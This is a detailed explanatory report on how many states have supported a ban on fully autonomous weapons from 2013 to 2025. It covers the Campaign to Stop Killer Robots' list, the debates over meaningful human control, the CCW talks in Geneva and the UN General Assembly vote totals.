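# How many states back a ban on fully autonomous weapons, 2013–2025

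## What a ban would forbid, and where states take positions

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots", and diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapons systems. In April 2013 a group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots), which presses governments to ban these weapons by treaty and keeps count of those that agree. Other counts have followed, and the totals range from 30 states to more than 150. Much of that spread comes from differences in what was counted. A government can condemn a weapon in a speech, vote for a resolution about it or ask for a treaty on it without doing the other two.

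### The weapon

In this debate, a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it does by itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, applies the term to weapons that select a target and apply force to it without human intervention (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2025). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors register heat, movement, shape, speed or a radar signal, and it fires when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape and infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore knows what kind of thing the weapon is meant to hit but, as the ICRC pointed out in a 2026 position paper, cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where.

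In the remotely piloted drones that flew over Afghanistan, Iraq and Yemen, a person made the final decision to fire, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots*. The MQ-9 Reaper can take off, land and fly to set points without help, but the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes autonomy in navigation, so these functions don't make it one. The same machine can be an autonomous weapon or not, depending on whether a person decides to fire. South Korea has placed automated gun towers in the Demilitarized Zone on its border with the North. Their sensors detect movement and alert a command centre, where soldiers judge whether the person is a threat and decide whether to shoot. One of the developers said that the original version could fire automatically, and that customers asked for safeguards because they feared the gun might make a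 mistake.

The ICRC's definition also covers some old and simple weapons, including mines, certain "loitering" munitions (which circle an area until they find a target) and the guns that ships use against incoming missiles. Human Rights Watch put landmines in a separate class of "automatic" weapons because it considered their response to a trigger simple and predictable. The United States affirmed in November 2015 that there was "broad agreement" that lethal autonomous weapon systems did not exist, while the ICRC wrote ten years later that armed forces were already using weapons that function autonomously. Technology had advanced by then, but the two statements also define the weapons differently. The word "fully" narrows the class. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) explained that campaigners calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons want to prohibit those that lack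 meaningful human control.

Government experts in Geneva have drafted a definition close to the ICRC's. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can still meet this definition if an operator sets the target's parameters. Delegates in one session heard, according to a UN transcript, that a weapon also counts if it receives only a category of targets and itself determines which objects to engage. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reported in January 2026 that the chair had changed "user" to "operator" and restored "identify". Adding or removing a task can change which weapons the rules cover, because a weapon must perform every task on the list to fall under them.

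### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the degree of human judgement over an attack that supporters of a ban want the law to require. Brazil, Chile and Mexico pointed out in the Geneva talks that the phrase is not an existing legal standard (Human Rights Watch, 2021). Governments disagree over what the human has to do and when, but few dispute the general idea. Human Rights Watch reviewed the public statements of 97 countries in 2020 and found that the vast majority regarded human decision-making, control or judgement as critical to whether a weapon is acceptable and lawful.

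On a strict reading, a person who knows the scene must assess each attack. The legal argument for this starts from the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. Human Rights Watch argued in its briefing paper that this balance depends on the circumstances at the moment of attack, that a slight change in them can alter the answer, and that no programmer can prepare a machine for every case. Telling a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier trying to surrender, may also depend on tone of voice or body language. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* concluded that human input at an earlier stage cannot replace control during use, so militaries may have to design these weapons to operate at human speed.

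Under a looser reading, a commander can exercise control by setting limits beforehand. Under the Geneva draft, for example, states should restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a human and that they can deactivate it in time. A commander could meet all of these conditions without ever seeing the target. One reason to want this latitude is speed. The Netherlands has said that the shorter the response time, the more automatically its Goalkeeper ship gun and Patriot missiles need to operate, though operators monitor them continuously.

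The draft's wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", allows both readings because the amount of control can vary with the situation. Supporters and opponents of a ban both invoke human control. Two governments can endorse the principle in the same words and still disagree about whether a particular weapon violates it. In July 2022, Russia, India and the United States argued that autonomous weapons can reduce civilian casualties and ensure human control, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022).

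### Four positions a government can take

A complete ban would forbid states from developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. It would not forbid military autonomy in general, which the Campaign does not oppose. Human Rights Watch, in its essay on the growing movement, argued that a flat prohibition is clearer and easier to enforce than regulation, and that it stigmatises the weapon. It also argued that regulation would let governments acquire the weapons, which they would then be tempted to use illegally. The favoured precedent is the 1995 protocol that pre-emptively banned blinding lasers. The comparison is imperfect because "meaningful human control" is harder to verify than the presence of a laser, and its definition leaves some of the room for interpretation that a ban is supposed to remove. A ban can also be partial, outlawing use but not development or production.

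*Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) describes a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and uses in all circumstances and set limits and requirements for the rest. The ICRC has recommended a treaty of this design, which would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to apply force against people, and place strict restrictions on all others. Under such a treaty, a gun tower that fired on people by itself would be illegal, while a ship's gun that shoots down missiles would remain lawful under conditions.

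The scope of a ban depends on which weapons the first tier prohibits. The Geneva draft prohibits chiefly those that cannot comply with the existing laws of war, and the ICRC holds that existing law already rules some types out. Human Rights Watch wants to prohibit every weapon that by its nature lacks meaningful human control, and every autonomous weapon that targets people. Supporting a ban is compatible with supporting a two-tier approach. Human Rights Watch once urged states to ban rather than regulate, but by 2021 it was asking for prohibitions together with positive obligations for the remaining systems. Whether a government that wants a two-tier treaty also "supports a ban" therefore depends on who is counting. A two-tier text also need not be a treaty. Blanchard and Goussac note that states could use the same design in a text that merely describes current law. Creating new obligations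 would require what UN documents call a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or a protocol added to one.

Some governments prefer a non-binding declaration, a code of conduct or a restatement of the law. In 2021 Portugal proposed that states compile the existing rules relevant to autonomous weapons, on the model of the Montreux Document on private military and security companies, and said that doing so would not prejudice a later treaty. Several opponents of a treaty nevertheless took up the idea as a way forward, and the Philippines called it a "distraction". A government may support a declaration as a step towards binding rules or as a way to avoid them, and one cannot tell which from its support alone.

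India, Russia and the United States argued in 2021 that no new rules are needed because existing international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, is sufficient. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States held the same position. They are right that this law applies whatever the technology and places its duties on people, which supporters of a treaty also accept. The ICRC replies that states read the law differently, so some may develop and use weapons that others consider unlawful. In practice this position overlaps with the preceding one, because a government can believe that the law is adequate and still sign a declaration restating it.

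### The two venues

Most of the argument has taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty opened for signature in 1981. It has five protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The 128 states that have joined are called High Contracting Parties (Farge 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). They decide by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion defined as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority", so one state can block a decision that all the others want.

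An objecting state can also stop a meeting. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda because its representatives could not travel to Geneva. Two of the five days were taken up by procedure, and the remaining three were held informally behind closed doors. More often the objector weakens the text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that delegates at the CCW conference of November 2026 replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" after Russia objected. The adopted texts are therefore a poor guide to what most parties want. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise noted that any deal was likely to rest on a low common denominator.

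In the UN General Assembly in New York, every member state has a vote, including those outside the CCW. Resolutions pass by majority, and no country has a veto. The Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, votes first, and the full Assembly, or plenary, votes again some weeks later. A resolution on these weapons is only a recommendation, even for the states that voted for it, so a yes vote commits a government to far less than joining a treaty would.

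The Assembly can, however, start a treaty negotiation, as it did for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Willing states can also negotiate outside the UN, which is how they produced the 1997 treaty on antipersonnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch recommended in 2022 that supporters of a treaty take one of these routes and decide by vote. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so the powers that object in Geneva could stay out. Human Rights Watch argues that a treaty can also influence states that do not join, citing the United States, which has not joined the cluster munitions treaty and, as of 2021, had launched only one strike with such weapons since the treaty's adoption.

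Governments disagree about the venue as well as the rules. Blanchard and Goussac learned from confidential interviews with diplomats that a small group of mostly Western states regards the CCW as the only proper forum for autonomous weapons. Treaty supporters appear to have kept the General Assembly's work modest and complementary to the CCW talks in Geneva to keep that group cooperating.

### From the first debate to the deadlock of 2021

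Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons in November 2012. States first debated the matter in May 2013, at the UN Human Rights Council, after Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, urged national moratoriums in a report. Later that year the CCW parties agreed to convene a meeting of experts. Representatives of more than 85 countries met informally in May 2014 and April 2015, for nine days in all, and a third informal meeting followed in April 2016. In December 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017 and admits observers from other states and from non-governmental organisations.

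Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed in August 2018 that the CCW negotiate a binding instrument on meaningful human control. The CCW's expert group did not take that step, but in 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles. They affirm, among other things, that international humanitarian law applies to all weapon systems, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to machines, and that the interaction between human and machine should ensure lawful use. The principles left open the choice between a treaty, a political declaration and a clarification of existing law, on which the experts reached no consensus.

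The parties then scheduled four weeks of meetings for 2020 and 2021, aiming for results by their review conference in December 2021. The pandemic delayed the work. At the conference, most parties called for a binding instrument, and the Non-Aligned Movement, speaking for more than 100 states, called the need urgent. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a binding protocol. Because the conference decided by consensus, their opposition blocked it, and the conference told the experts only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Switzerland and 15 other states complained in a joint statement that repeating earlier discussions did not do justice to the task.

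With the Geneva talks deadlocked, counts of supporters became more important to the debate, but they measure four different things. The first is how many states have called for a ban; the Campaign counted 30 in 2019. The second is how many have voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which more than 150 have done since 2023. The third is how many want a binding treaty, which need not be a complete ban. The fourth is how many are ready to negotiate a treaty now, on the existing text, rather than only supporting one in principle. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that had declared themselves ready to do so, 66 of them parties to the CCW.

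## The list of states calling for a ban, 2013 to 2020

On 30 May 2013, in the first UN debate on the subject, Pakistan recommended that the international community prohibit "lethal autonomous robotics", as delegates then called fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign counted it as the first state to call for a ban. The ban list had 30 states by October 2019 and still had 30 in August 2020.

### How a state got onto the list

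The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published the list in short papers, which it reissued as states joined. The Campaign's *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2020) dates each state's entry from the public statement in which its government called for a prohibition. Twenty-eight of the 30 dates fall on days when the CCW met. The exceptions are Pakistan, which spoke at the Human Rights Council, and Namibia, which spoke at the General Assembly.

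Governments did not sign anything to join the list, so the Campaign had to judge whether a delegate's words amounted to a call for a ban. Delegates sometimes made this easier. The Campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, wrote reports on the Geneva meetings, and *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016) records that Chile's representative told campaigners to "put us on the list". The Campaign also used the list to press other governments. In her April 2018 *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, Wareham welcomed the four states added that week and told the remaining delegations to expect more questions at home about their position on a ban.

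States entered the list only when they called for a ban, sometimes years after they first raised concerns about the weapons. Cuba supported a moratorium in May 2013, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, but called for a ban and entered the list a year later. Brazil objected to the weapons in the same debate and joined in November 2017.

| Year | States added | Total at year-end |
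|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Pakistan | 1 |
| 2014 | Ecuador, Egypt, Holy See, Cuba | 5 |
| 2015 | Ghana, Bolivia, State of Palestine, Zimbabwe | 9 |
| 2016 | Algeria, Costa Rica, Mexico, Chile, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru, Argentina, Venezuela, Guatemala | 19 |
| 2017 | Brazil, Iraq, Uganda | 22 |
| 2018 | Austria, China, Djibouti, Colombia, El Salvador, Morocco | 28 |
| 2019 | Jordan, Namibia | 30 |
| 2020 (to August) | none | 30 |

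Half of the 30 states are Latin American, eight are African, five are Asian or Middle Eastern, and two are European (Austria and the Holy See). In 2020, Human Rights Watch named six countries as investing heavily in autonomous weapons (China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States). Only China is also among the 30. Four of the 30 (Egypt, Ghana, Namibia and Zimbabwe) had not joined the CCW, so ban supporters made up 26 of its 125 parties, about a fifth.

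The pandemic partly explains the standstill in 2020, because almost every state on the list had joined at a CCW meeting and the organisers postponed the session due to open that August. But only two states had joined in 2019, when the expert group met twice. Brazil held a seminar on the weapons in February 2020, and Germany held an online forum with more than 60 countries in April, but no state joined the list at either event.

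### Ten new names in 2016

The list doubled in 2016, and every state that joined except Algeria was Latin American. Five joined at the April meeting of experts and five at the CCW's review conference in December. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Moving forward in 2016* names the states and the meetings where they joined, but doesn't explain why so many joined within nine months.

Regional organising may have helped. SEHLAC, a Latin American disarmament network, joined the steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April, published a briefing in Spanish and sent its author to the December conference. The Campaign's *Making the Case for Action*, issued shortly before that conference, invited states to join the 14 already listed. Four Latin American states called for a ban that April, which is consistent with SEHLAC's influence but doesn't show that it persuaded anyone.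 Ecuador, Cuba and Bolivia had called for a ban earlier.

The diplomatic calendar is another partial explanation. The December conference had to decide whether to replace informal talks with a formal expert group, which gave delegations a reason to state a position. Panama, Peru and Venezuela spoke on the subject in their own name at a multilateral meeting for the first time that week, and all three called for a ban. As far as the public record goes, none of them had changed its position.

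### The reasons governments gave

States most often objected on the moral ground that a machine should not decide whether a person lives or dies. Chile made this objection in 2015, a year before it called for a ban, and Cuba called it unethical to give a weapon the capacity to make that decision. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, told the General Assembly in 2019 that "we cannot allow machines to decide over human life and death". Human Rights Watch also quotes two states that did not support a ban treaty, Bulgaria and Cambodia, making much the same point.

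Supporters also had to explain why existing law was not enough. Chile and Cuba argued that it was insufficient. Brazil instead argued in 2017 that some autonomous weapons would be incompatible with existing humanitarian and human rights law. One could reply that a treaty would then add nothing, and New Zealand reasoned this way in 2019, saying that international law already set limits and that it would work with those. The United Kingdom had told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that existing law was sufficient and that it would not support a ban, according to UN Geneva (2013). Brazil's argument is still compatible with wanting a treaty, since a government may want an explicit prohibition because others interpret the present rules differently.

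Pakistan warned that the weapons might increase the use of force and that nobody would be able to restrict them once they were developed. The Express Tribune's *UN human rights expert demands freeze on robot weapons* quotes its delegate, Mariam Aftab, citing the precedent of drones, which the United States had used for strikes inside Pakistan. Iraq, Jordan and Peru feared an arms race, and Algeria feared that armed groups would acquire the weapons. Ghana expressed the concern of countries without advanced arms industries more bluntly in 2015, saying that "proponents of these systems believe they will not be the victims".

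At least eight of the 30 states, Pakistan and Chile among them, cited the pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers. The precedent mattered because nearly everyone in the early debates agreed that fully autonomous weapons did not exist. Mexico called its proposal preventive for that reason, and Egypt asked in April 2016 what difficulty there could be in banning something that nobody had. The United Kingdom drew the opposite conclusion at the same meeting, that it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define". The British point has some force, because a ban must specify what it covers. But Gro Nystuen, a Norwegian expert who addressed the meeting, observed that negotiators usually settle the definition of a weapon at the end of treaty talks, so the lack of one is a weak reason not to start them.

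### Human Rights Watch's survey of 97 countries

In August 2020, Human Rights Watch published a survey of every country known to have stated its views on fully autonomous weapons at a multilateral meeting since 2013. Its sources are public: statements at the UN, recordings of the Geneva sessions, national policy documents and attendance at the eight CCW meetings held from 2014 to 2019, supplemented by the organisation's own notes. A short entry for each country describes its concerns, its view of human control and its position on a ban. The survey has no formal scale, but the entries repeatedly describe countries as having called for a ban, rejected one, not supported one or not commented. In the survey, thirty countries had called for a ban.

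The survey leaves out countries that never spoke. Twenty CCW parties had attended at least one of the eight meetings without making a statement, and another 20 had attended none. Their silence does not indicate whether they would accept a ban.

Wareham researched and wrote the survey while coordinating the Campaign, which Human Rights Watch had co-founded, and some of the survey's footnotes cite the Campaign's reports. The survey has the same 30 names as the Campaign's list, but because the two tallies are not independent, their agreement does not confirm how the Campaign classified doubtful cases. The survey is still useful for checking the list because it describes and cites the statement behind nearly every name.

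Human Rights Watch (2020) announced in its press release that most of the 97 countries wanted a new treaty to retain human control. According to the country entries, only around 40 had asked for new international rules in their own name, so "most" seems to rely on joint statements by groups of states.

### China and Bolivia

China joined the list on 13 April 2018, when it first said it wanted to negotiate a CCW protocol prohibiting the use of fully autonomous weapons. When the Campaign asked what the proposal covered, the Chinese delegation replied that it supported a ban on use, but not on development or production (Wareham, 2018, *Report on Activities*). Under such a ban, a state could still build the weapons and keep them ready. The Campaign added China to the list anyway, with an asterisk and a note.

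The list should have had 29 names by the Campaign's own definition of a ban, which covers development, production and use. China's position still set it apart from the other permanent members of the Security Council, none of which wanted new law. But by August 2020, according to Human Rights Watch, China had not explicitly repeated its call for a ban treaty.

No state left the list between 2013 and 2020, so the total is the number of states that had called for a ban at some point, and some of them may have lost interest. Bolivia called for a ban on 17 April 2015, at the only CCW meeting on the subject that it attended, and had not spoken about the weapons again by August 2020. It counted the same as Cuba, which had attended every meeting and pressed for a ban throughout.

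### Joint statements

In March 2018 Venezuela submitted a working paper on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 125 mostly developing states. In it, the movement called for a binding instrument "stipulating prohibitions and regulations" on the weapons. On 9 April Benin, speaking for a group of African states, said that fully autonomous weapons not under human control "should be banned" and recommended concluding a treaty "at the earliest". The same day, Human Rights Watch (2018) welcomed the African statement as an addition to the list of supporters.

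The Campaign did not list states merely for belonging to either group. It described the groups' joint calls in a note beneath the names and encouraged governments to confirm them in national statements. Djibouti called for a ban four days after Benin spoke, but most African states did not do the same.

The Campaign was right not to count every member of the Non-Aligned Movement, which would have more than quadrupled its total. Belarus and the Philippines are members, but neither had supported a ban treaty in its own name by August 2020. In the joint paper, the movement also asked for regulations alongside prohibitions, which is closer to a two-tier approach than to a complete ban. Similarly, South Africa has called since April 2018 for a treaty to regulate the weapons. The Campaign was less careful in its commentary, stating in its March 2020 paper that the movement and all its members had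 "continued to call for a ban".

### Parliaments and ministers

Human Rights Watch recorded that Belgium's parliament voted in July 2018 to back outlawing these weapons. The government did not explicitly propose a treaty, and the Campaign left Belgium off the list. The Independent's *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting* gave the correct total of 26 that year but wrongly named Belgium as a recent addition. In December 2019, Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, instructed his foreign minister to advance international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. Canada was not listed either, because its officials had not supported negotiating a treaty.

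Germany is harder to reconcile with the entry rule. Its foreign minister, Heiko Maas, publicly called for a ban in September 2018, and two successive coalition agreements had committed the government to work towards one. But German diplomats declined to support treaty negotiations and, with France, proposed a non-binding political declaration. The Campaign evidently required the government to support making the law that would impose a ban, in addition to a minister's endorsement.

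### A ban or a duty of human control

Human Rights Watch told the April 2018 meeting that the Campaign considered a requirement of meaningful human control "the same thing" as a prohibition, provided that the control was truly meaningful. This is sound, because a law that requires such control over every attack forbids any weapon that attacks without it. Austria, Brazil and Chile took this approach in August 2018, when they proposed a treaty on human control over a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets. All three were on the list of states calling for a ban, but their proposal described what humans must do and only implied the prohibition. Ecuador supported the proposal, and the main alternative before the meeting was the Franco-German declaration.

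If the two demands are equivalent, however, the Campaign applied its rule unevenly. In the survey, Human Rights Watch describes Colombia's statement of April 2018 as a call for a treaty to retain meaningful human control, and Colombia is on the list. Luxembourg asked in March 2019 for a binding instrument obliging states to maintain human control, and Sri Lanka proposed one centred on meaningful human control in October 2019, but neither is on the list. Colombia's full statement may have been stronger than the summary suggests, but the states that narrowly qualified for the list still seem to differ little from those that narrowly missed it. In May 2018, the Campaign itself counted at least 32 states that wanted to negotiate new law on the weapons, when only 26 were on the ban list.

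### The declared opponents

The Campaign also listed states firmly opposed to negotiating a treaty. In March 2020 it named eight: Australia, France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its *Country Views on Killer Robots* (November 2018) had named twelve, these eight plus Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden.

Much of the apparent decline in opposition comes from a change of wording. The 2018 paper listed states that "do not support" negotiating a treaty, while the later paper listed states that had expressed "firm opposition". None of the four states dropped from the list had come out in support of treaty negotiations by August 2020. South Korea remained among the eight listed, although its recorded position was milder than some of the others. It was wary of weapons without meaningful human control and considered negotiations premature.

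The 97 countries in the survey included 30 supporters and eight opponents. The positions of the other 59 varied widely. Ireland was interested in regulating the weapons, and Kazakhstan saw an "obvious" need for a binding measure to prohibit or regulate them. Estonia was "unpersuaded" that a new treaty was necessary. Ukraine had supported opening the talks in 2013 and had never commented on a ban.

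## The General Assembly votes from 2023

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and another in each of the next two years. All three passed with more than 150 votes. None of them bans a weapon or opens treaty negotiations, so governments that disagree about a ban could vote for the same text.

### What the Assembly asked for

In resolution 78/241, of 22 December 2023, the Assembly asked Secretary-General António Guterres for a report on the challenges that these weapons raise. It also put the subject on its agenda for the following year, which Stop Killer Robots (2023) welcomed as another forum for states to act. The request was modest, given that Guterres and the president of the ICRC had jointly called for new international law two months earlier, and Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

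Some governments that voted yes wanted to go further than the resolution. After the vote, Egypt's representative told the First Committee that an algorithm must not have full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Guterres published the report in August 2024. It drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

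In resolution 79/62, of 2 December 2024, the Assembly approved two days of "open informal consultations" in New York to discuss Guterres's report. Every UN member could attend, including those outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) explained that the consultations had to complement the work of the CCW's expert group in Geneva and support its mandate.

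The Assembly also noted, but did not endorse, the Secretary-General's repeated calls to "urgently conclude" a treaty with prohibitions and regulations. Human Rights Watch wrote that the resolution contained no mandate to negotiate because a small number of states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed one. Stop Killer Robots likewise blamed a few "highly-militarised" states for cutting the text down. The United States voted for the final text.

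Before adopting resolution 79/62, the plenary voted separately on 19 of its paragraphs and kept them all, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. A government could vote against a paragraph and still vote for the resolution, so the final vote may not show objections to individual paragraphs.

### The consultations of May 2025

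Officials from 96 countries, about half the UN's membership, attended informal consultations on lethal autonomous weapons systems in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that at least two dozen of those countries had not joined the CCW. The sessions covered legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions (Reaching Critical Will, *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025).

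Several delegations raised human rights, which the Geneva talks had mostly set aside to focus on the laws of war. Algeria argued that the weapons "fundamentally challenge the right to life" because they remove human judgement from decisions to use lethal force. El Salvador and Ireland raised similar concerns. Austria, Costa Rica and Guatemala were among the states worried about accountability, since it is unclear whom a court could hold responsible if a weapon does something unlawful that its operator could not predict. Many states called for a treaty, and most of these wanted it to strictly prohibit unpredictable systems.

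Russia's delegate told the First Committee that November that the consultations had amounted to a limited number of states repeating well-known positions, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The charge of repetition is partly fair, because many of the positions were familiar from Geneva. The complaint about attendance is weaker, because 96 countries is a respectable turnout for a two-day informal meeting, and some of them have no vote in the CCW.

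### "With a view to future negotiations"

In resolution 80/57, of 1 December 2025, the Assembly's main request was for the CCW parties, which meet in Geneva, to work towards completing "the set of elements for an instrument" that their expert group was drafting, "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly also encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", without specifying where or in what form, but did not order a second round of consultations.

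That request is the closest the three resolutions come to asking for a treaty. The operative paragraphs, which contain the Assembly's decisions and requests, don't describe the instrument as legally binding, and the Assembly set no date for negotiations. It also addressed the request to a body in which any one party can block a decision. The CCW parties agreed in November 2026 to develop rules by 2028, but Russia's opposition weakened the agreement, according to an Associated Press story in Arab News.

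The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) comes closest to a prohibition in its preamble, which gives background and reasons. There, members reaffirm that any weapon that "cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law must not be used". Governments that consider existing law sufficient can accept this statement because it only restates that law. They can also accept the acknowledgement that new technologies might help protect civilians in some circumstances.

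The preamble became milder in one respect. The 2024 version noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls to conclude negotiations urgently, while the 2025 version notes his calls to "commence" them and adds his remark that the work in Geneva is moving in the right direction. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called the result "a modest approach" and said it was extremely disappointing that the text did not reflect what the campaign takes to be the majority's wish for a treaty.

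### The totals, in committee and plenary

The same 193 member states can vote in the First Committee and again in the plenary, yet the totals differ every year.

| Year | Resolution | Committee: yes | Plenary: yes | Plenary: no | Plenary: abstained | Plenary: no vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164 | 152 | 4 | 11 | 26 |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 161 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 156 | 164 | 6 | 7 | 16 |

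Much of the difference between committee and plenary totals comes from attendance, because delegates must vote during the short time the voting machine is open. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), the votes on draft resolutions about outer space take less than a minute each. In 2024 the yes total rose by five between committee and plenary. The post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the rise to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, and the official roll call lists all five as voting yes in the plenary.

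Delegates also sometimes vote by mistake. They can tell the UN secretariat afterwards how they meant to vote, but this does not change the roll call. In 2025, Estonia told the secretariat that it had meant to vote for a paragraph on nuclear disarmament. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) still lists it as abstaining, with a note of its intended vote.

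The gap between the committee and plenary votes was largest in 2023, when the yes total fell from 164 to 152. The plenary voted three days before Christmas, and 26 members cast no vote. Many delegates had probably gone home, although this can't be confirmed from the totals alone. The low plenary figure makes the next year's total look like a surge. Human Rights Watch took the rise from 152 to 166 as evidence of "wide and growing state support", but the yes total in the committee fell from 164 to 161 over the same period. Support has been broad since 2023 and has changed little, at 91 per cent of plenary votes cast that year, 90 per cent in 2024 and 93 per cent in 2025.

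In the autumn of 2026, 163 states voted for a fourth resolution in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The comparable figure is the committee's 156 from the year before, so support rose by seven votes. Comparing the 163 with the plenary's 164 would make it look like a slight fall.

### Who changed sides between 2024 and 2025

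Ten states moved between yes, no and abstention from one plenary vote to the next.

| Vote in 2024 | Vote in 2025 | States |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | Yes | Estonia, Fiji, India, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania |
| Abstained | No | Israel |
| Yes | Abstained | Argentina |
| Yes | No | Burundi, United States |

The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) confirms that Argentina, Burundi and the United States voted yes that year. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no in both 2024 and 2025. China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained in both years. Syria and Ukraine abstained in 2024 but neither abstained nor voted no in 2025.

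Six states switched to yes and three switched away from it, which alone would have raised the yes total by three. The total instead fell by two because 16 members cast no vote in 2025, up from nine in 2024.

**The United States.** The American reversal is the most consequential, and its motive has to be inferred. The United States had resisted a negotiating mandate in 2024, so it may have objected to the words "with a view to future negotiations" in the 2025 text. But its other votes point to a broader change of policy under an administration that took office between the two resolutions. On the day it opposed 80/57, it also voted against a resolution on military AI and another on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). On an unrelated subject, a nuclear-weapon-free zone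 in the Middle East, it also moved from abstaining in 2024 to voting no in 2025.

The committee's votes on individual paragraphs of the military AI resolution may also help explain why the United States voted against 80/57. It cast the only vote against three of those paragraphs, two of which, by Russia's account, affirmed that human rights law applies to military AI. The Assembly affirmed much the same about autonomous weapons in 80/57, but it had also done so in 2024, when the United States voted yes. An objection on this point could therefore explain the no vote only if American policy had changed since then.

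**Argentina, Israel and Burundi.** Argentina's voting changed partly in line with that of the United States. It too went from abstaining to voting no on the Middle East zone, and it joined the United States in opposing the resolution on nuclear command. Israel also opposed both AI resolutions. This suggests that Argentina and Israel were aligning themselves with Washington, though their votes on autonomous weapons don't prove it. Burundi's no is harder to explain, but it was probably deliberate rather than a delegate pressing the wrong button, because Burundi opposed all three resolutions on the same day.

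**India and the other new yes votes.** India has repeatedly helped to block treaty negotiations in Geneva, and its yes vote in 2025 did not require it to stop. The Assembly had dropped the New York consultations and left the next step to the CCW, where India has a veto. That change may have made the text easier to accept for India and for the four new supporters that belong to NATO (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania). This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Poland and Türkiye, also NATO members, kept abstaining.

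Russia, Belarus and Iran gave more detail about their views when explaining their votes on the military AI resolution. In UN Transcripts, Russia's delegate called it unacceptable to exaggerate the risks of military AI and argued that its use in weapons can reduce errors. In resolution 80/57, the Assembly lists an arms race, miscalculation and escalation among its concerns, so Russia's objection would apply there too. Iran considered it premature to claim that humanitarian and human rights law fully apply to AI, which may be why it abstained on a text affirming that both apply to autonomous weapons.

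Belarus wanted military AI discussed in existing bodies, and named the CCW's expert group as one of them. But it voted against resolution 80/57, in which the Assembly praised that group and asked the CCW's parties to complete the group's work, so a preference for holding the talks in Geneva cannot be the whole reason for its opposition.

### How the ban-list states voted

The resolutions do not measure support for a ban, because some of the 30 states on the Campaign's list did not vote for them. In the 2025 plenary, 23 of the 30 voted yes. Argentina, China and Nicaragua abstained, and Bolivia and Venezuela have no recorded vote. The Holy See and the State of Palestine are UN observers and cannot vote. In 2024, 25 of the 30 voted yes, because Argentina and Bolivia also supported that year's resolution.

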